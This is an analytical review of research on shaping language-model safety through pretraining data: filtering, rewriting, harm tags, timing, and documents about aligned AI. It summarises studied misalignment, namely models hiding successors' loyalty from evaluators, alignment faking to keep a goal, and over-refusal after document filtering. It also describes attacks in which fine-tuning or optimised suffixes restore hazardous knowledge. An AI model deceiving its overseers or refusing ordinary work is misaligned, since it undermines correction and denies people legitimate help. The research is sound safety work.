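The blocklist removes nearly all harmful documents, but about seven of every eight documents it removes are harmless, because harmless documents outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1. Adding the classifier keeps nine tenths of the text that would otherwise be lost, but leaves almost six times as many harmful documents in the corpus as the blocklist alone.

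The harmless documents that a filter removes also tend to come from the same few subjects. Suppose 10 million of the harmless documents concern biology or medicine. The blocklist could reach its 7.5% average by removing 60% of those and only 1.6% of everything else. The model would lose much of its knowledge of biology and little of its knowledge of other subjects, and the loss might not show up on a general benchmark.

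The *Deep Ignorance* blocklist includes terms such as "bioinformatics", "inactivated vaccine" and "vertebrate cells". In one test set, it flagged 98.2% of the harmful documents, but its reported precision and accuracy imply that it also flagged about 69% of the harmless ones. Many of the harmless documents were biology papers, or web pages that the blocklist had already flagged, so the rate on ordinary text is far lower.

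### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, 500 billion in pretraining and 50 billion in mid-training. Their strictest filter used the blocklist alone throughout and removed 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of mid-training documents. A milder version added the classifier in mid-training and removed 4.96% of the documents there. The researchers repeated a little text when training the filtered models so that every model processed the same number of tokens. The comparison therefore measures the effect of losing particular documents. It doesn't measure the effect of having less text overall, which a developer already short of text would also face.

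The researchers tested hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on dual-use biology. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so they discarded 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version that hides the list of options and checks which answer the model gives the highest probability. Guessing scores 25% on either version.

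| Test | Unfiltered | Blocklist throughout | Classifier added in mid-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, options shown | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Hazardous biology, options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 76.4% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 47.1% | 47.3% | 54.1% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 55.8% | 55.9% | 55.8% |
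| Average of the four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

The filtered models did little or no better than guessing when the answer options were hidden. When the options were shown, they kept half or slightly more of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing, perhaps because a model can rule out implausible answers without knowing the right one.

The milder filter's apparent gain of almost two points in general ability comes almost entirely from LAMBADA. The unfiltered model scored 47.1% on LAMBADA in this comparison and 51.9% in a later check, so the test is too unstable to show that filtering helps. On the other three tests, the average fell by 0.8 points with the blocklist alone and rose by 0.1 with the milder filter.

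The 1.7-point fall on MMLU is the most worrying result for capability. Only four of MMLU's 57 subjects overlap heavily with the filtered biology. If the subjects counted equally, scores on those four would have to fall by about 24 points to explain the whole drop, which would probably leave the model guessing on them. Another model, filtered with the classifier in pretraining but with the blocklist alone in mid-training, also scored 43.2%. This suggests that strict filtering in mid-training caused the drop, which would make sense, since almost a quarter of the mid-training text came from academic papers. But only one model was trained per filter, so a difference of this size could also be seed variation.

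Filtering added at most 0.83% to the computing operations needed for training, including labelling examples and training the classifier. The overhead looks larger in processor time, since the filtering run used 80 processors for about a day and a half, or about 2,900 processor-hours, compared with about 15,600 to train one model. The filter probably used its processors less efficiently than training did. A developer can reuse the filtered text for later models, so both figures overstate the overhead per model.

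### Does the ignorance last?

Anyone with a model's weights can try to restore the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 24,453 papers about dual-use biology, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best post-training safeguards the researchers tested.

Harmless fine-tuning is a more common threat, since companies routinely adapt models to their own documents. Training on Wikipedia text left the filtered models' hazardous knowledge unchanged. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's activations when it processes harmful text. Training on unrelated text can restore knowledge that was only suppressed, but it can't teach a model hazardous facts it never learned.

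The filtered models could still use hazardous information supplied to them, and did well on 1,000 questions that each came with a research abstract containing the answer. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence worked against fine-tuning combined with supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is a modest amount of training for a determined attacker, but they expect good data to be harder to obtain than computing power.

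A company that keeps its weights private could use the same weakness to make up for some of the knowledge that filtering removes. The researchers suggest letting the model read a database of dual-use knowledge when it answers trusted users. A vaccine scientist might then recover much of what the filter removed, while other users would not.

### Anthropic's experiment

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar comparison at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The researchers tried six ways of finding information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons so that they could remove it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions did best on their test documents, with an F1 score of 0.96, but running it over an entire corpus would have been too expensive. They chose a much smaller fine-tuned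 model, which scored 0.94.

Chen and colleagues also tried having Sonnet judge documents in a second step after the small model. Hazardous-knowledge scores then rose slightly instead of falling. They suspect this happened because their test documents, which language models had written, were too unlike real training text. A developer who picks a filter by its score on artificial examples could therefore pick a bad one, and would find out only after training a model on the filtered text.

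At the threshold the researchers highlight, the filtered model answered 30.8% of WMDP questions correctly, compared with 33.7% for the unfiltered model. Guessing scores 25%, so filtering removed 2.9 of the 8.7 points above chance, or 33%. Scores for prose, code, general knowledge and harmless chemistry and biology did not fall significantly. The mathematics results were noisy, rising at some thresholds and falling at others. Both models were trained on the same number of documents, because the researchers drew the filtered set from a larger pool.

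When the filter was too aggressive, harmless chemistry and biology suffered most, as expected from false positives. The researchers chose their threshold after seeing the trade-offs at several, so a repeat might give a slightly worse result. They describe the model only as medium-sized and don't give the share of text removed, which makes it hard to compare their filter with the one in *Deep Ignorance*. According to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), OpenAI has also filtered biosecurity text from a released model, but companies rarely describe their pretraining in detail.

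Neither experiment measured over-refusal. O'Brien and colleagues tested models without instruction training, and Chen and colleagues report only knowledge and text-prediction scores. Their results show that filtering can leave general knowledge intact, but not how an assistant built on a filtered model would respond to harmless questions related to the removed subject.

### Removing tokens instead of documents

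A document filter has to keep or discard each document whole. If a 1,000-word article about farming has 50 words on how a bird flu virus mutates, discarding it loses 950 harmless words and keeping it leaves 50 that the developer wanted to remove. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) avoided this choice by filtering individual tokens.

The researchers trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. They could not afford models large enough to contain much knowledge about weapons, so they used medicine to represent dangerous knowledge and biology to represent the related knowledge that a developer would want to keep.

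Because labelling millions of tokens by hand is impractical, Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into many separate features. A language model then described each feature. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, and extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. They then trained a small classifier on these labels to label the whole corpus.

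The experiment compared two ways of using the classifier. Loss masking leaves the medical tokens in the text but doesn't train the model to predict them. Removal replaces them with a placeholder, so the model neither reads them nor learns to predict them. Masking keeps sentences intact, but a model might still learn some medicine from predicting the words around the masked tokens.

The researchers express the effect as a slowdown in compute. With token removal, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute, a slowdown of more than 7,000 times. Document filtering produced a slowdown of about 30 times. Both kinds of filtering had larger effects on larger models.

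The figure of 7,000 is less exact than it sounds because it seems to depend on extrapolation. Rathi and Radford read it from the trend in their unfiltered models, which span about a 100-fold range of compute. An unfiltered model with 1/7,000 of the compute would be far smaller than any they trained. The figure also measures how well models predict medical text, which is the skill that the filter stops training.

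Other tests still show a large loss. The filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored near chance on two medical exams. Token filtering cut the correctness of answers to common health questions by a factor of ten or more. One model's answer wrongly described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores but did not affect scores in other sciences or non-scientific subjects. For 521-million-parameter models, the researchers also varied the threshold to remove between 3% and 50% of training tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering damaged biology less than document filtering did. Stricter thresholds made models worse at everything, though larger models made up some of the difference by learning more from the remaining text. A developer with a mediocre classifier could therefore set a strict threshold and avoid part of the capability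 loss by using more training compute.

The best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on about 11% of tokens, and even a small increase in labelling errors made filtering much less effective. Medicine may be an easy case because it has a distinctive vocabulary and plenty of labelled text, whereas experts disagree about where to draw the line between safe and dangerous virology.

The missing knowledge was again hard to restore. At 1.8 billion parameters, an attacker needed about 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens to undo token removal as to undo RMU, a method for making a trained model unlearn a subject. Undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU. This makes document filtering look much less durable than *Deep Ignorance* suggests, although the two experiments removed different subjects from models of different sizes.

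### When filtering backfires

These filters target factual subjects, while filters for toxic language, such as insults and slurs, have an older and more mixed record. An early large study was *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) by Shayne Longpre and colleagues. Rathi and Radford summarise this line of work as finding that models trained on smaller amounts of toxic text produced less of it, but were worse at recognising it and harder to train to respond well to toxic requests.

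Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether leaving toxic text in the training data could help. They trained versions of OLMo 1B on different mixtures of clean and toxic text. The toxic text came from 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. The clean text, according to the technology news site The Decoder, was C4, a filtered collection of web pages.

More toxic training text made the base models more toxic. But it also gave toxicity a clearer direction in the models' activations that overlapped less with other concepts. Li and colleagues then reduced toxicity with inference-time intervention, a form of steering. Afterwards, models trained on toxic text had a better trade-off between low toxicity and general ability than those trained without it.

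Young's geometric theory of the alignment tax suggests why. If a model has seen few examples of toxicity, its toxicity direction may overlap with harmless directions, such as those for anger or slang. Pushing activations away from toxicity then also disturbs the harmless concepts. With more examples, the model can separate them, and a developer can suppress toxicity without damaging the harmless concepts.

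Testing the base model would not reveal this drawback of filtering. Removing toxic text makes the base model less toxic with no obvious loss of capability, but each further reduction in toxicity later lowers capability more than it would in a model trained on unfiltered text. The finding comes from one-billion-parameter models and depends on a later detoxification step, without which the model trained on 4chan is more toxic.

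Filtering has a different problem in image models, where later training removes much of its benefit. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter image generator on datasets containing between 0% and 9.6% unsafe images, such as images of violence or nudity. They gave each model 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of them written to elicit unsafe images.

| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe share of generated images |
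|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% (the original collection) | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

Filtering had no measurable effect on image quality. FID, a standard measure that compares the statistics of generated and real images, was 28.1 for the fully filtered model and 27.9 for the model trained on the original collection (lower is better). Scores for how well images matched their prompts and for how much people were predicted to like them also hardly changed. On ordinary prompts, about 1% of images were unsafe whatever the training data.

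But the filtered model still produced many unsafe images. Friedrich and colleagues tested whether this was because their classifier had missed unsafe images in the training data. They trained another model only on images that four separate classifiers all judged safe, and the rate of unsafe outputs fell from 16.6% to 13.6%. At least two of the other three classifiers flagged only 1% of the images in the original filtered set, too few to explain the remaining unsafe outputs. The model can apparently combine safe elements, such as knives and people, into an unsafe picture, such as a stabbing.

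The researchers then fine-tuned every model on a small set of attractive photographs that all four classifiers judged safe. The unsafe rate of the fully filtered model rose by 8.7 points, to 25.3%. The rates of the models trained on the larger collections, which included some unsafe images, rose by between 4.4 and 6.0 points, and the ranking stayed the same. Before fine-tuning, the fully filtered model's unsafe rate was 4.1 points lower than that of the model trained on the original collection. These figures imply that fine-tuning cut the gap to at most about 1.3 points.

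In *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, harmless fine-tuning restored nothing. Friedrich and colleagues think the photographs made their models generally more capable and realistic, and so better at producing unsafe images too.

### Knowledge and behaviour

To explain these conflicting results, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in only a few documents. It works less well for propensities, such as a tendency to be rude or to go along with harmful requests, because these require no special information. A model that has never read a virology paper can't work out its contents from the rest of the internet, but it can learn to insult people from text that contains no hate speech. It may also need examples of bad behaviour to recognise what it should refuse.

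They tested the second half of this idea on two 1.7-billion-parameter models from the *Safety Pretraining* project, one of which had trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. The models had similar general ability. The filtered model was only slightly harder to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests, but substantially easier to mislead with a prompt full of examples of compliance.

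The result fits the hypothesis, but it is weak evidence on its own. The two *Safety Pretraining* models are about a quarter the size of the *Deep Ignorance* models and were trained on different data, and their filter had a much vaguer target. Any of these differences could explain why filtering had less effect. O'Brien and colleagues warn against extending the finding to large models.

Rathi and Radford tested more directly whether a model can refuse questions about a subject it doesn't know. They trained their filtered chat models to refuse health questions while answering ordinary requests, then tested them on new examples of both. If recognising a subject requires knowledge of it, the filtered models should have done badly.

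The outcome depended on the filtering method. After token removal, the model refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. After loss masking, it refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model. After document filtering, it refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. This was severe over-refusal, although the model's general benchmark scores had not noticeably declined.

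Rathi and Radford think the model with token removal succeeds because it only has to notice unfamiliar words. This would also explain why filtering toxicity is different. Most toxic sentences are common words arranged in a hostile way, so even a model that has never seen such sentences would know the words. In support of their explanation, they found that filtered models could tell medical text from other text about as well as the unfiltered model, but struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. A developer who wanted a model to discuss one and refuse the other would have trouble if the filter removed both.

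*No Safe Dose* partly supports this with evidence from image models. The amount of nudity and sexual content that the models produced closely followed the share of unsafe images in their training data, but the amount of hate and self-harm content did not. A model needs to have seen something like a naked body to draw one, while whether a picture is hateful often depends on context. Yet even the model trained on no unsafe images produced many of them, so models can evidently assemble visual knowledge from harmless data more easily than they can assemble knowledge of virology.

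The distinction therefore seems broadly right, with two qualifications. First, filtering does reduce bad behaviour in the base model, in both the toxicity experiments and the image models, but it causes problems later, when the developer wants to control or adapt the model. Second, a filter for knowledge can also interfere with refusal if it removes whole documents, so targeting facts doesn't by itself protect the later assistant.

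Many real risks include some harms that require specialized knowledge and others that don't. Writing a convincing phishing email takes none, while breaking into a power station takes a lot. A filter for "cybercrime" would cover both but would probably have little lasting effect on phishing. It could also remove much of the security knowledge that defenders use.

A better test would train three models on the same corpus, one with a technical subject removed, one with the same amount of toxic text removed, and one with nothing removed. All three would get the same post-training before the researchers measured capability, refusals and resistance to fine-tuning. The closest existing studies filter for behaviour as one part of a larger experiment. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* includes a model trained only on safe text, and Tice and colleagues (2026) include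 experiments that filter out text about misaligned AI.

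## Timing experiments: adding safety material earlier or later

A developer can rewrite harmful text, or add text that shows how to respond to it, instead of removing it. The developer must then choose how early in training to start. Two groups have compared early and late starts. One measured slightly higher capability with an early start and the other slightly lower, but both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

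### Rewriting, refusals and harm tags

One of the groups used material from *Safety Pretraining*, the project by Pratyush Maini and colleagues that also produced the completion tests for base models. Maini's team scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) and treated each page according to its score.

Llama 3.1 8B rewrote pages scoring 1 to 3 to keep the facts and explain why the subject is sensitive. One original page was little more than a caption for a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota. In the new version, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains what lynchings were. The rewritten text came to more than 100 billion tokens.

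The researchers turned pages scoring 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant politely declines a harmful request and explains why. They then rewrote the dialogues as educational articles that state the moral lesson.

Their remaining measure keeps harmful text but labels it. The researchers inserted a special marker, called a harm tag, at random places in harmful passages, so the model learned to predict the tag in harmful text. A search method called SafeBeam uses these predictions when the model writes. It keeps several candidate continuations and calculates how likely the tag is to come next in each. It discards the half where the tag is most likely and continues with the most probable of the remaining candidates.

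*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) proposes inserting short reflections on safety at regular intervals in the pretraining text. It argues that filtering and rewriting control what a model reads, but may not be enough to control how the model generalises from it.

### Comparison with ordinary text

*Safety Pretraining* compared 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on different data mixtures. The table gives average accuracy on nine benchmarks, accuracy on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, and attack success rate. The researchers measured attack success rate after giving every model the same instruction tuning, which included refusals, and then fine-tuning each one on harmless mathematics.

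| Pretraining text | Average of nine benchmarks | GSM8K | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42.8% | 7.0% | 38.8% |
| Safe pages only | 42.7% | 5.7% | 43.8% |
| Safe and rewritten pages | 43.5% | 7.7% | 33.6% |
| Safe and rewritten pages, refusals and moral education | 42.9% | 4.7% | 20.0% |

The full mixture halved the attack success rate, and average capability hardly changed. Its GSM8K score was the lowest of the four, 2.3 points below that of the model trained on ordinary text, but that is a difference of only about 30 problems, and none of these models could do much mathematics. Its score on Winogrande, a test of common sense, rose by 3.1 points. A few benchmarks were too hard for models this small to reveal a loss. On MMLU, for example, all four scored between 27% and 29%, and guessing would score 25%.

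Training only on safe pages made the model less safe than training on ordinary text did. The researchers suggest that a model trained without harmful content doesn't learn how to respond to it. Li and colleagues had a similar finding about toxic text.

Harm tags combined with the other measures brought the attack success rate down to about 8%. Timing mattered a lot. When the researchers introduced the tags only in instruction tuning, the rate after mathematics fine-tuning was about 30%. However, the capability comparison doesn't include a model with harm tags, so it doesn't show whether the safest version is less capable.

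The evidence on over-refusal is mixed. The researchers tested the models on 300 harmless requests about sensitive topics and report that safety pretraining did not make them less helpful. But in the paper's introduction, they mention a modest effect on helpfulness from over-refusal.

The extra compute was large for a model this small. Training a model takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, and running one takes roughly two. If the seven-billion-parameter model scored the whole 600-billion-token corpus, scoring alone used more compute than training. Writing 100 billion new tokens with an eight-billion-parameter model would add at least another quarter of the training compute. A developer can reuse the scores and the new text, and the overhead shrinks relative to training as the trained model grows. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the same scoring would add about 3% to the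 training compute.

The idea of marking bad text during pretraining is a few years older. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) labelled each sentence or line of code as good or bad, then asked the trained model for good text. Their models had only 124 million parameters. Labelling from the start cut the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Performance was about the same as with ordinary training on language tasks, but worse on code. They also took ordinary models that were 50% or 90% trained and used labels for the rest of training. On avoiding personal information, where lower scores are better, labelling from the start gave 0.0013 and labelling from halfway gave 0.0018. The models that started late also saw fewer labels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing. The larger experiments have the same problem.

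### Starting after 0%, 20% or 60% of training

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, by Dylan Sam and colleagues, tested timing directly. It shares some authors with *Safety Pretraining* and used the same material, model design and sources of text. Training each 1.7-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens took six to seven days on 32 processors.

One model received the safety material from the beginning. Two others trained only on safe pages at first, then received the material, one after 20% of training and the other after 60%. The fourth trained only on safe pages throughout. In this experiment, a later start therefore meant that the model trained for longer without any harmful content, even in rewritten form.

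| Safety material starts after | Average of seven benchmarks | TriviaQA | Average without TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% of training | 37.2% | 12.7% | 41.3% |
| 20% | 36.7% | 10.0% | 41.2% |
| 60% | 35.6% | 5.8% | 40.5% |
| Never (safe pages only) | 36.1% | 6.0% | 41.1% |

The model given safety material earliest did best on average, beating the model that started at 60% by 1.6 points and the one trained on safe pages alone by 1.1. Sam and colleagues conclude that adding the material earlier appears mildly beneficial, and they attribute this to the quality of the synthetic text.

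Most of the advantage comes from TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions. Without it, the model with the earliest start leads the one trained on safe pages alone by only 0.2 points. The TriviaQA scores are also suspiciously low. Models of the same design scored 33% to 35% in *Safety Pretraining*. There, the model trained on safe pages did slightly better than the one with all the rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons. On the seven benchmarks the two papers share, those two models differ by 0.1 points.

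The way the questions were asked may explain this. Sam and colleagues gave the models no worked examples for TriviaQA. Without them, a base model may have learned an answer but fail to give it in the short form required for scoring. Much of the synthetic text consists of conversations, so a model trained on more of it may simply be better at answering questions. That skill is useful, but models gain it in post-training anyway, so the lead might not last.

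### Safety depends on how the model writes

The safest starting point depended on the decoding method, the procedure that picks each next token. With ordinary sampling, the model chose randomly from the ten most likely tokens, favouring those with higher probability. The other method, SafeBeam, relies on the harm tags.

| Test | Safest start with ordinary sampling | Safest start with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
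| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further fine-tuning on mathematics | 20% | 0% |
| Under an optimised attack | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

In the optimised attack, a program searched for a string of characters that, added to a harmful request, would make the model begin its answer with "Sure". It ran a separate search against each model.

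With ordinary sampling, a short delay was usually best, and the base model trained only on safe pages was the least safe of the four. SafeBeam did best when the model learned about the tags from the start, except under attack, when a delay was better. Sam and colleagues call that exception surprising, and their explanation for the other SafeBeam results doesn't cover it.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) cites this experiment as showing that earlier safety interventions produce more robust models. This fits most of the SafeBeam results but not those from ordinary sampling, where starting 20% of the way through training worked as well as or better than starting immediately.

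With ordinary sampling, an early start again helped a little with over-refusal, as models that started at 0% or 20% complied slightly more often with harmless Alpaca requests. With SafeBeam, earlier starts led to somewhat more refusals, but a larger share of the remaining answers were helpful. Most Alpaca instructions look nothing like harmful ones, so a model could pass this test and still refuse a question about killing a computer process.

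### Timing or amount?

Starting earlier also means using more safety material. The model that started 20% of the way through training was trained on about 80% as much as the model that started immediately, and the one that started at 60% was trained on about 40% as much. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that timing must matter too, because safety did not rise steadily with the amount of material.

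The reply is reasonable for safety, provided the differences between models are real, but much less persuasive for capability. TriviaQA scores fell from 12.7% to 10.0% to 5.8% as the amount of synthetic text fell, then stayed about the same when there was none. The amount alone could explain that pattern. To separate the effect of timing from the effect of amount, a developer would have to give every model the same number of tokens of safety material and vary only when they appeared.

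The experiment also lacks a model trained on ordinary, unfiltered text, so the capability scores can rank the starting points but can't show how much any of them reduces capability compared with ordinary training. *Safety Pretraining* includes that comparison for a start at 0% and found no average loss in capability, but nobody has made it for the later starts.

Each starting point also had only one pretraining run. The safety charts show a spread over five seeds, but those seeds changed only how the finished model sampled its answers. The capability scores are reported without a spread, and their ranking could easily change if the experiment were repeated.

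### Stories about well-behaved AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, used a different kind of safety material, text about well-behaved AI. Pretraining data contains a lot of writing about dangerous AI, from science fiction to research on deception, and a model asked to act as an AI assistant might behave like the AI in that writing. The researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, and they wanted to know whether text about well-behaved AI would have the opposite effect.

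They tested it on 4,174 scenarios, each with an aligned and a misaligned choice. In one, the model is designing its successor and can either make it faithful to the developers' goals or make it loyal to the model's own values and hide this from evaluators. For 2,671 of the scenarios, other language models wrote thousands of documents about AI systems in similar situations, including news articles, lecture transcripts and film plots. In the aligned versions, the AI takes the aligned action and the document explains why it rejected the misaligned one. The models wrote no documents for the remaining 1,503 scenarios, so the researchers could use those to check whether the effect generalises.

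The models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens in pretraining and 50 billion in mid-training. The documents made up about 1% of the text at each stage. The baseline reused the pretraining run from O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model.

| Base model | Misaligned choices, scenarios with documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
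| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked far better than filtering out bad ones, even though the broad filter flagged 9.3% of pretraining documents. Doing both reduced misaligned choices to 4% in the scenarios with documents.

The baseline model's 45% rate of misaligned choices may partly reflect the lack of a consistent tendency either way. With two options, picking a letter at random would give the misaligned choice 50% of the time, and the baseline was also the model most prone to favour an option because of its position. The documents may therefore have given the model a consistent tendency to choose aligned options where it had none. This would still be useful, but it differs from correcting a model that tended to choose misaligned ones.

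The documents also closely resembled the test. Tice and colleagues tried adding fiction instead, such as *Huckleberry Finn* rewritten to include a loyal AI companion, and it worked much less well. They suggest that the stories spend too many words on plot, or that a small model can't generalize from a low-stakes story to a high-stakes choice. The scenarios without documents are reassuring about the resemblance, but they use the same two-option format, and the same language model wrote them. A long task would be a stronger test, though the researchers note that their models are too weak for one.

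### Early and late insertion after post-training

To study timing, Tice and colleagues trained versions of the model that received the aligned documents either only during mid-training or only during an extra billion tokens of training afterward. All versions then had the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training. The table covers the scenarios for which documents existed, and its last column gives results when the model was instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless.

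| When the documents appeared | Tokens of documents | Base model | After post-training | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Mid-training only | 0.5 billion | 6.0% | 24.2% | 13.8% |
| Final billion tokens only | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 15.2% | 9.4% |

In the base models, later insertion had a stronger effect even with about a tenth of the material. Post-training then weakened that effect. Misaligned choices rose from 0.9% to 15.2% in the version with documents in the final billion tokens, but only from 9.2% to 13.2% in the version with documents throughout. The researchers attribute the rise to the post-training data, whose safety examples mostly concern toxic or dangerous requests and include little about deception or seeking power.

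The final difference between 13.2% and 15.2% is small. Across the eight ways of wording the questions, the standard errors were 1.5 and 0.7 points, so the gap is barely larger than its uncertainty, even before allowing for differences between training runs. With the instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the gap disappeared. On the scenarios without documents, inserting documents throughout training did better by roughly two to four points, depending on the instruction. Starting early may therefore help a little with generalisation, but a developer could get most of the benefit by adding the documents late in training.

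Documents added in mid-training had effects that lasted less well through post-training than those of the same amount added at the very end, which doesn't fit a simple account in which earlier material lasts longer. One possible reason is concentration, since the documents made up about 1% of the mid-training text but half of the final billion tokens.

Documents about misaligned AI also had unexpected effects. Inserting them throughout pretraining made the base model worse, but after post-training that model made fewer misaligned choices than the baseline, 26.9% compared with 34.9%. Inserting them late left the final model worse than the baseline, at about 45%. Tice and colleagues think early exposure to bad behaviour may have made that behaviour easier to correct in post-training, as Li and colleagues found with toxic text.

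The benefit may also be much smaller for developers whose ordinary training is stronger. Olmo 3 7B, which did not train on these documents, made the misaligned choice 15.2% of the time under the same conditions. It differs from the experimental models in many other ways, including far more training, so the comparison is rough. OpenAI has since tested the documents itself.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) gives a further reason not to rely on late insertion alone. In a fairly simple test setting, adding alignment material in mid-training improved an existing post-training recipe under favourable conditions. But its effects generalised inconsistently to behaviours the researchers had not demonstrated, and small amounts of conflicting data in later training could override them. The researchers did not add more seeds because extra mid-training runs were too expensive.

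### The capability cost of the documents

After post-training, Tice and colleagues tested the models on seven benchmarks. The table gives the averages and the four benchmarks that changed most.

| Model | Average | MMLU | ARC Easy | PIQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Text about AI filtered out | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Aligned documents throughout | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
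| Aligned documents in mid-training only | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| Aligned documents in final billion tokens | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.36 |

Here, starting early and inserting documents throughout lowered the average the most, by about four points, while inserting them late lowered it by about two. The researchers describe this as a minimal tax. ARC Easy, which consists of school science questions, and PIQA each fell by 11 points when documents were inserted throughout, and together they account for more than two thirds of that loss.

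Tice and colleagues also describe MMLU scores as largely consistent, which is true of the model with documents throughout. It lost two points, but both late versions fell from 0.53 to 0.47. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so luck in the choice of questions can't explain a six-point drop. Judging by these scores, a developer who cares mainly about general knowledge would do better to start early.

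The content of the aligned documents is unlikely to explain any of these losses, because if it damaged a particular ability, the damage should appear on the same benchmark each time. Adding the same documents to filtered text throughout training left PIQA at 0.66 and ARC Easy at 0.84, but lowered GSM8K to 0.24. Adding them late to filtered text left MMLU at 0.52. Adding the documents about misaligned AI throughout training lowered PIQA to 0.54.

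PIQA may also measure something other than physical common sense. O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered base model, which shares its pretraining with the baseline, scored 76%. After post-training, the baseline scored 66%, and the model with documents throughout was close to the 50% expected from guessing. Post-training probably didn't erase that much knowledge of everyday objects, so the models may have had trouble with the answer format, and that trouble could vary from run to run.

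The model that received documents throughout averaged between one and three points lower than both late versions for each of the three mixtures: aligned documents on ordinary text, aligned documents on filtered text, and misaligned documents on ordinary text. This suggests that starting early slightly lowers the average, regardless of the documents' content.

But the late versions seem to come from only two pretraining runs, the baseline and the filtered model, while each model with documents throughout needed its own run with the data in a different order. If those two runs happened to turn out well, all the late versions would share the advantage. The researchers mention data order as a possible cause. They also say that the developers of their pretraining text had tuned it for several of these benchmarks, so almost any addition might lower the scores.

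Repeated runs would settle this, but each takes about 20,000 processor-hours and costs $35,000 by the researchers' estimate. If average scores have a standard deviation of one point between runs, reliably detecting a two-point difference would take about six runs of each kind, at a total cost of about $420,000.

### Why timing might matter for safety

Sam and colleagues suggest that a model benefits from learning language and general knowledge first. Safety material that arrives too early may compete with this learning and leave the model with shallow rules, such as refusing when it sees certain words. If the material comes later, the model can attach it to concepts it already has, which would make it harder to remove through later fine-tuning. SafeBeam needs accurate predictions of the harm tag, which take long training to develop, so it would work better with an early start. In support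 of this, probes separated safe from harmful pages most clearly in models trained with the tags from the beginning.

The experiments with AI documents suggest that recency also matters. Documents in the final billion tokens had the largest effect on the base model, perhaps because a model's most recent training has had the least time to fade. Tice and colleagues, citing earlier work, describe an opposing effect they call alignment elasticity, a tendency for models to drift back towards what they learned in pretraining. This effect would help material spread over the whole of pretraining persist.

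They also propose a reason for adding safety material at any stage before post-training. A model might pick up a wrong goal early in post-training and then pretend to be aligned in order to keep it. A model that already leans towards the intended values would be less likely to do so. They did not test this idea, and their models are probably too weak to show such behaviour.

None of these explanations has much direct evidence. The idea that language should come first predicts that a 20% start will beat a 0% start. This is roughly what happened with ordinary sampling, but the researchers proposed the idea after seeing the result. They could test it by saving checkpoints after 20% of training and measuring whether models with better general language ability at that point retain more of the safety material.

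### Why the studies disagree about capability

The two experiments measured the effect of starting early under very different conditions.

| | Sam and colleagues | Tice and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.7 billion | 6.9 billion |
| Safety material | Rewritten web pages, refusals, moral lessons | Documents about AI choosing well |
| Text before a late start | Safe pages only | Ordinary web text |
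| Average score, early start minus late | +1.6 points (0% and 60%) | About −2 points |

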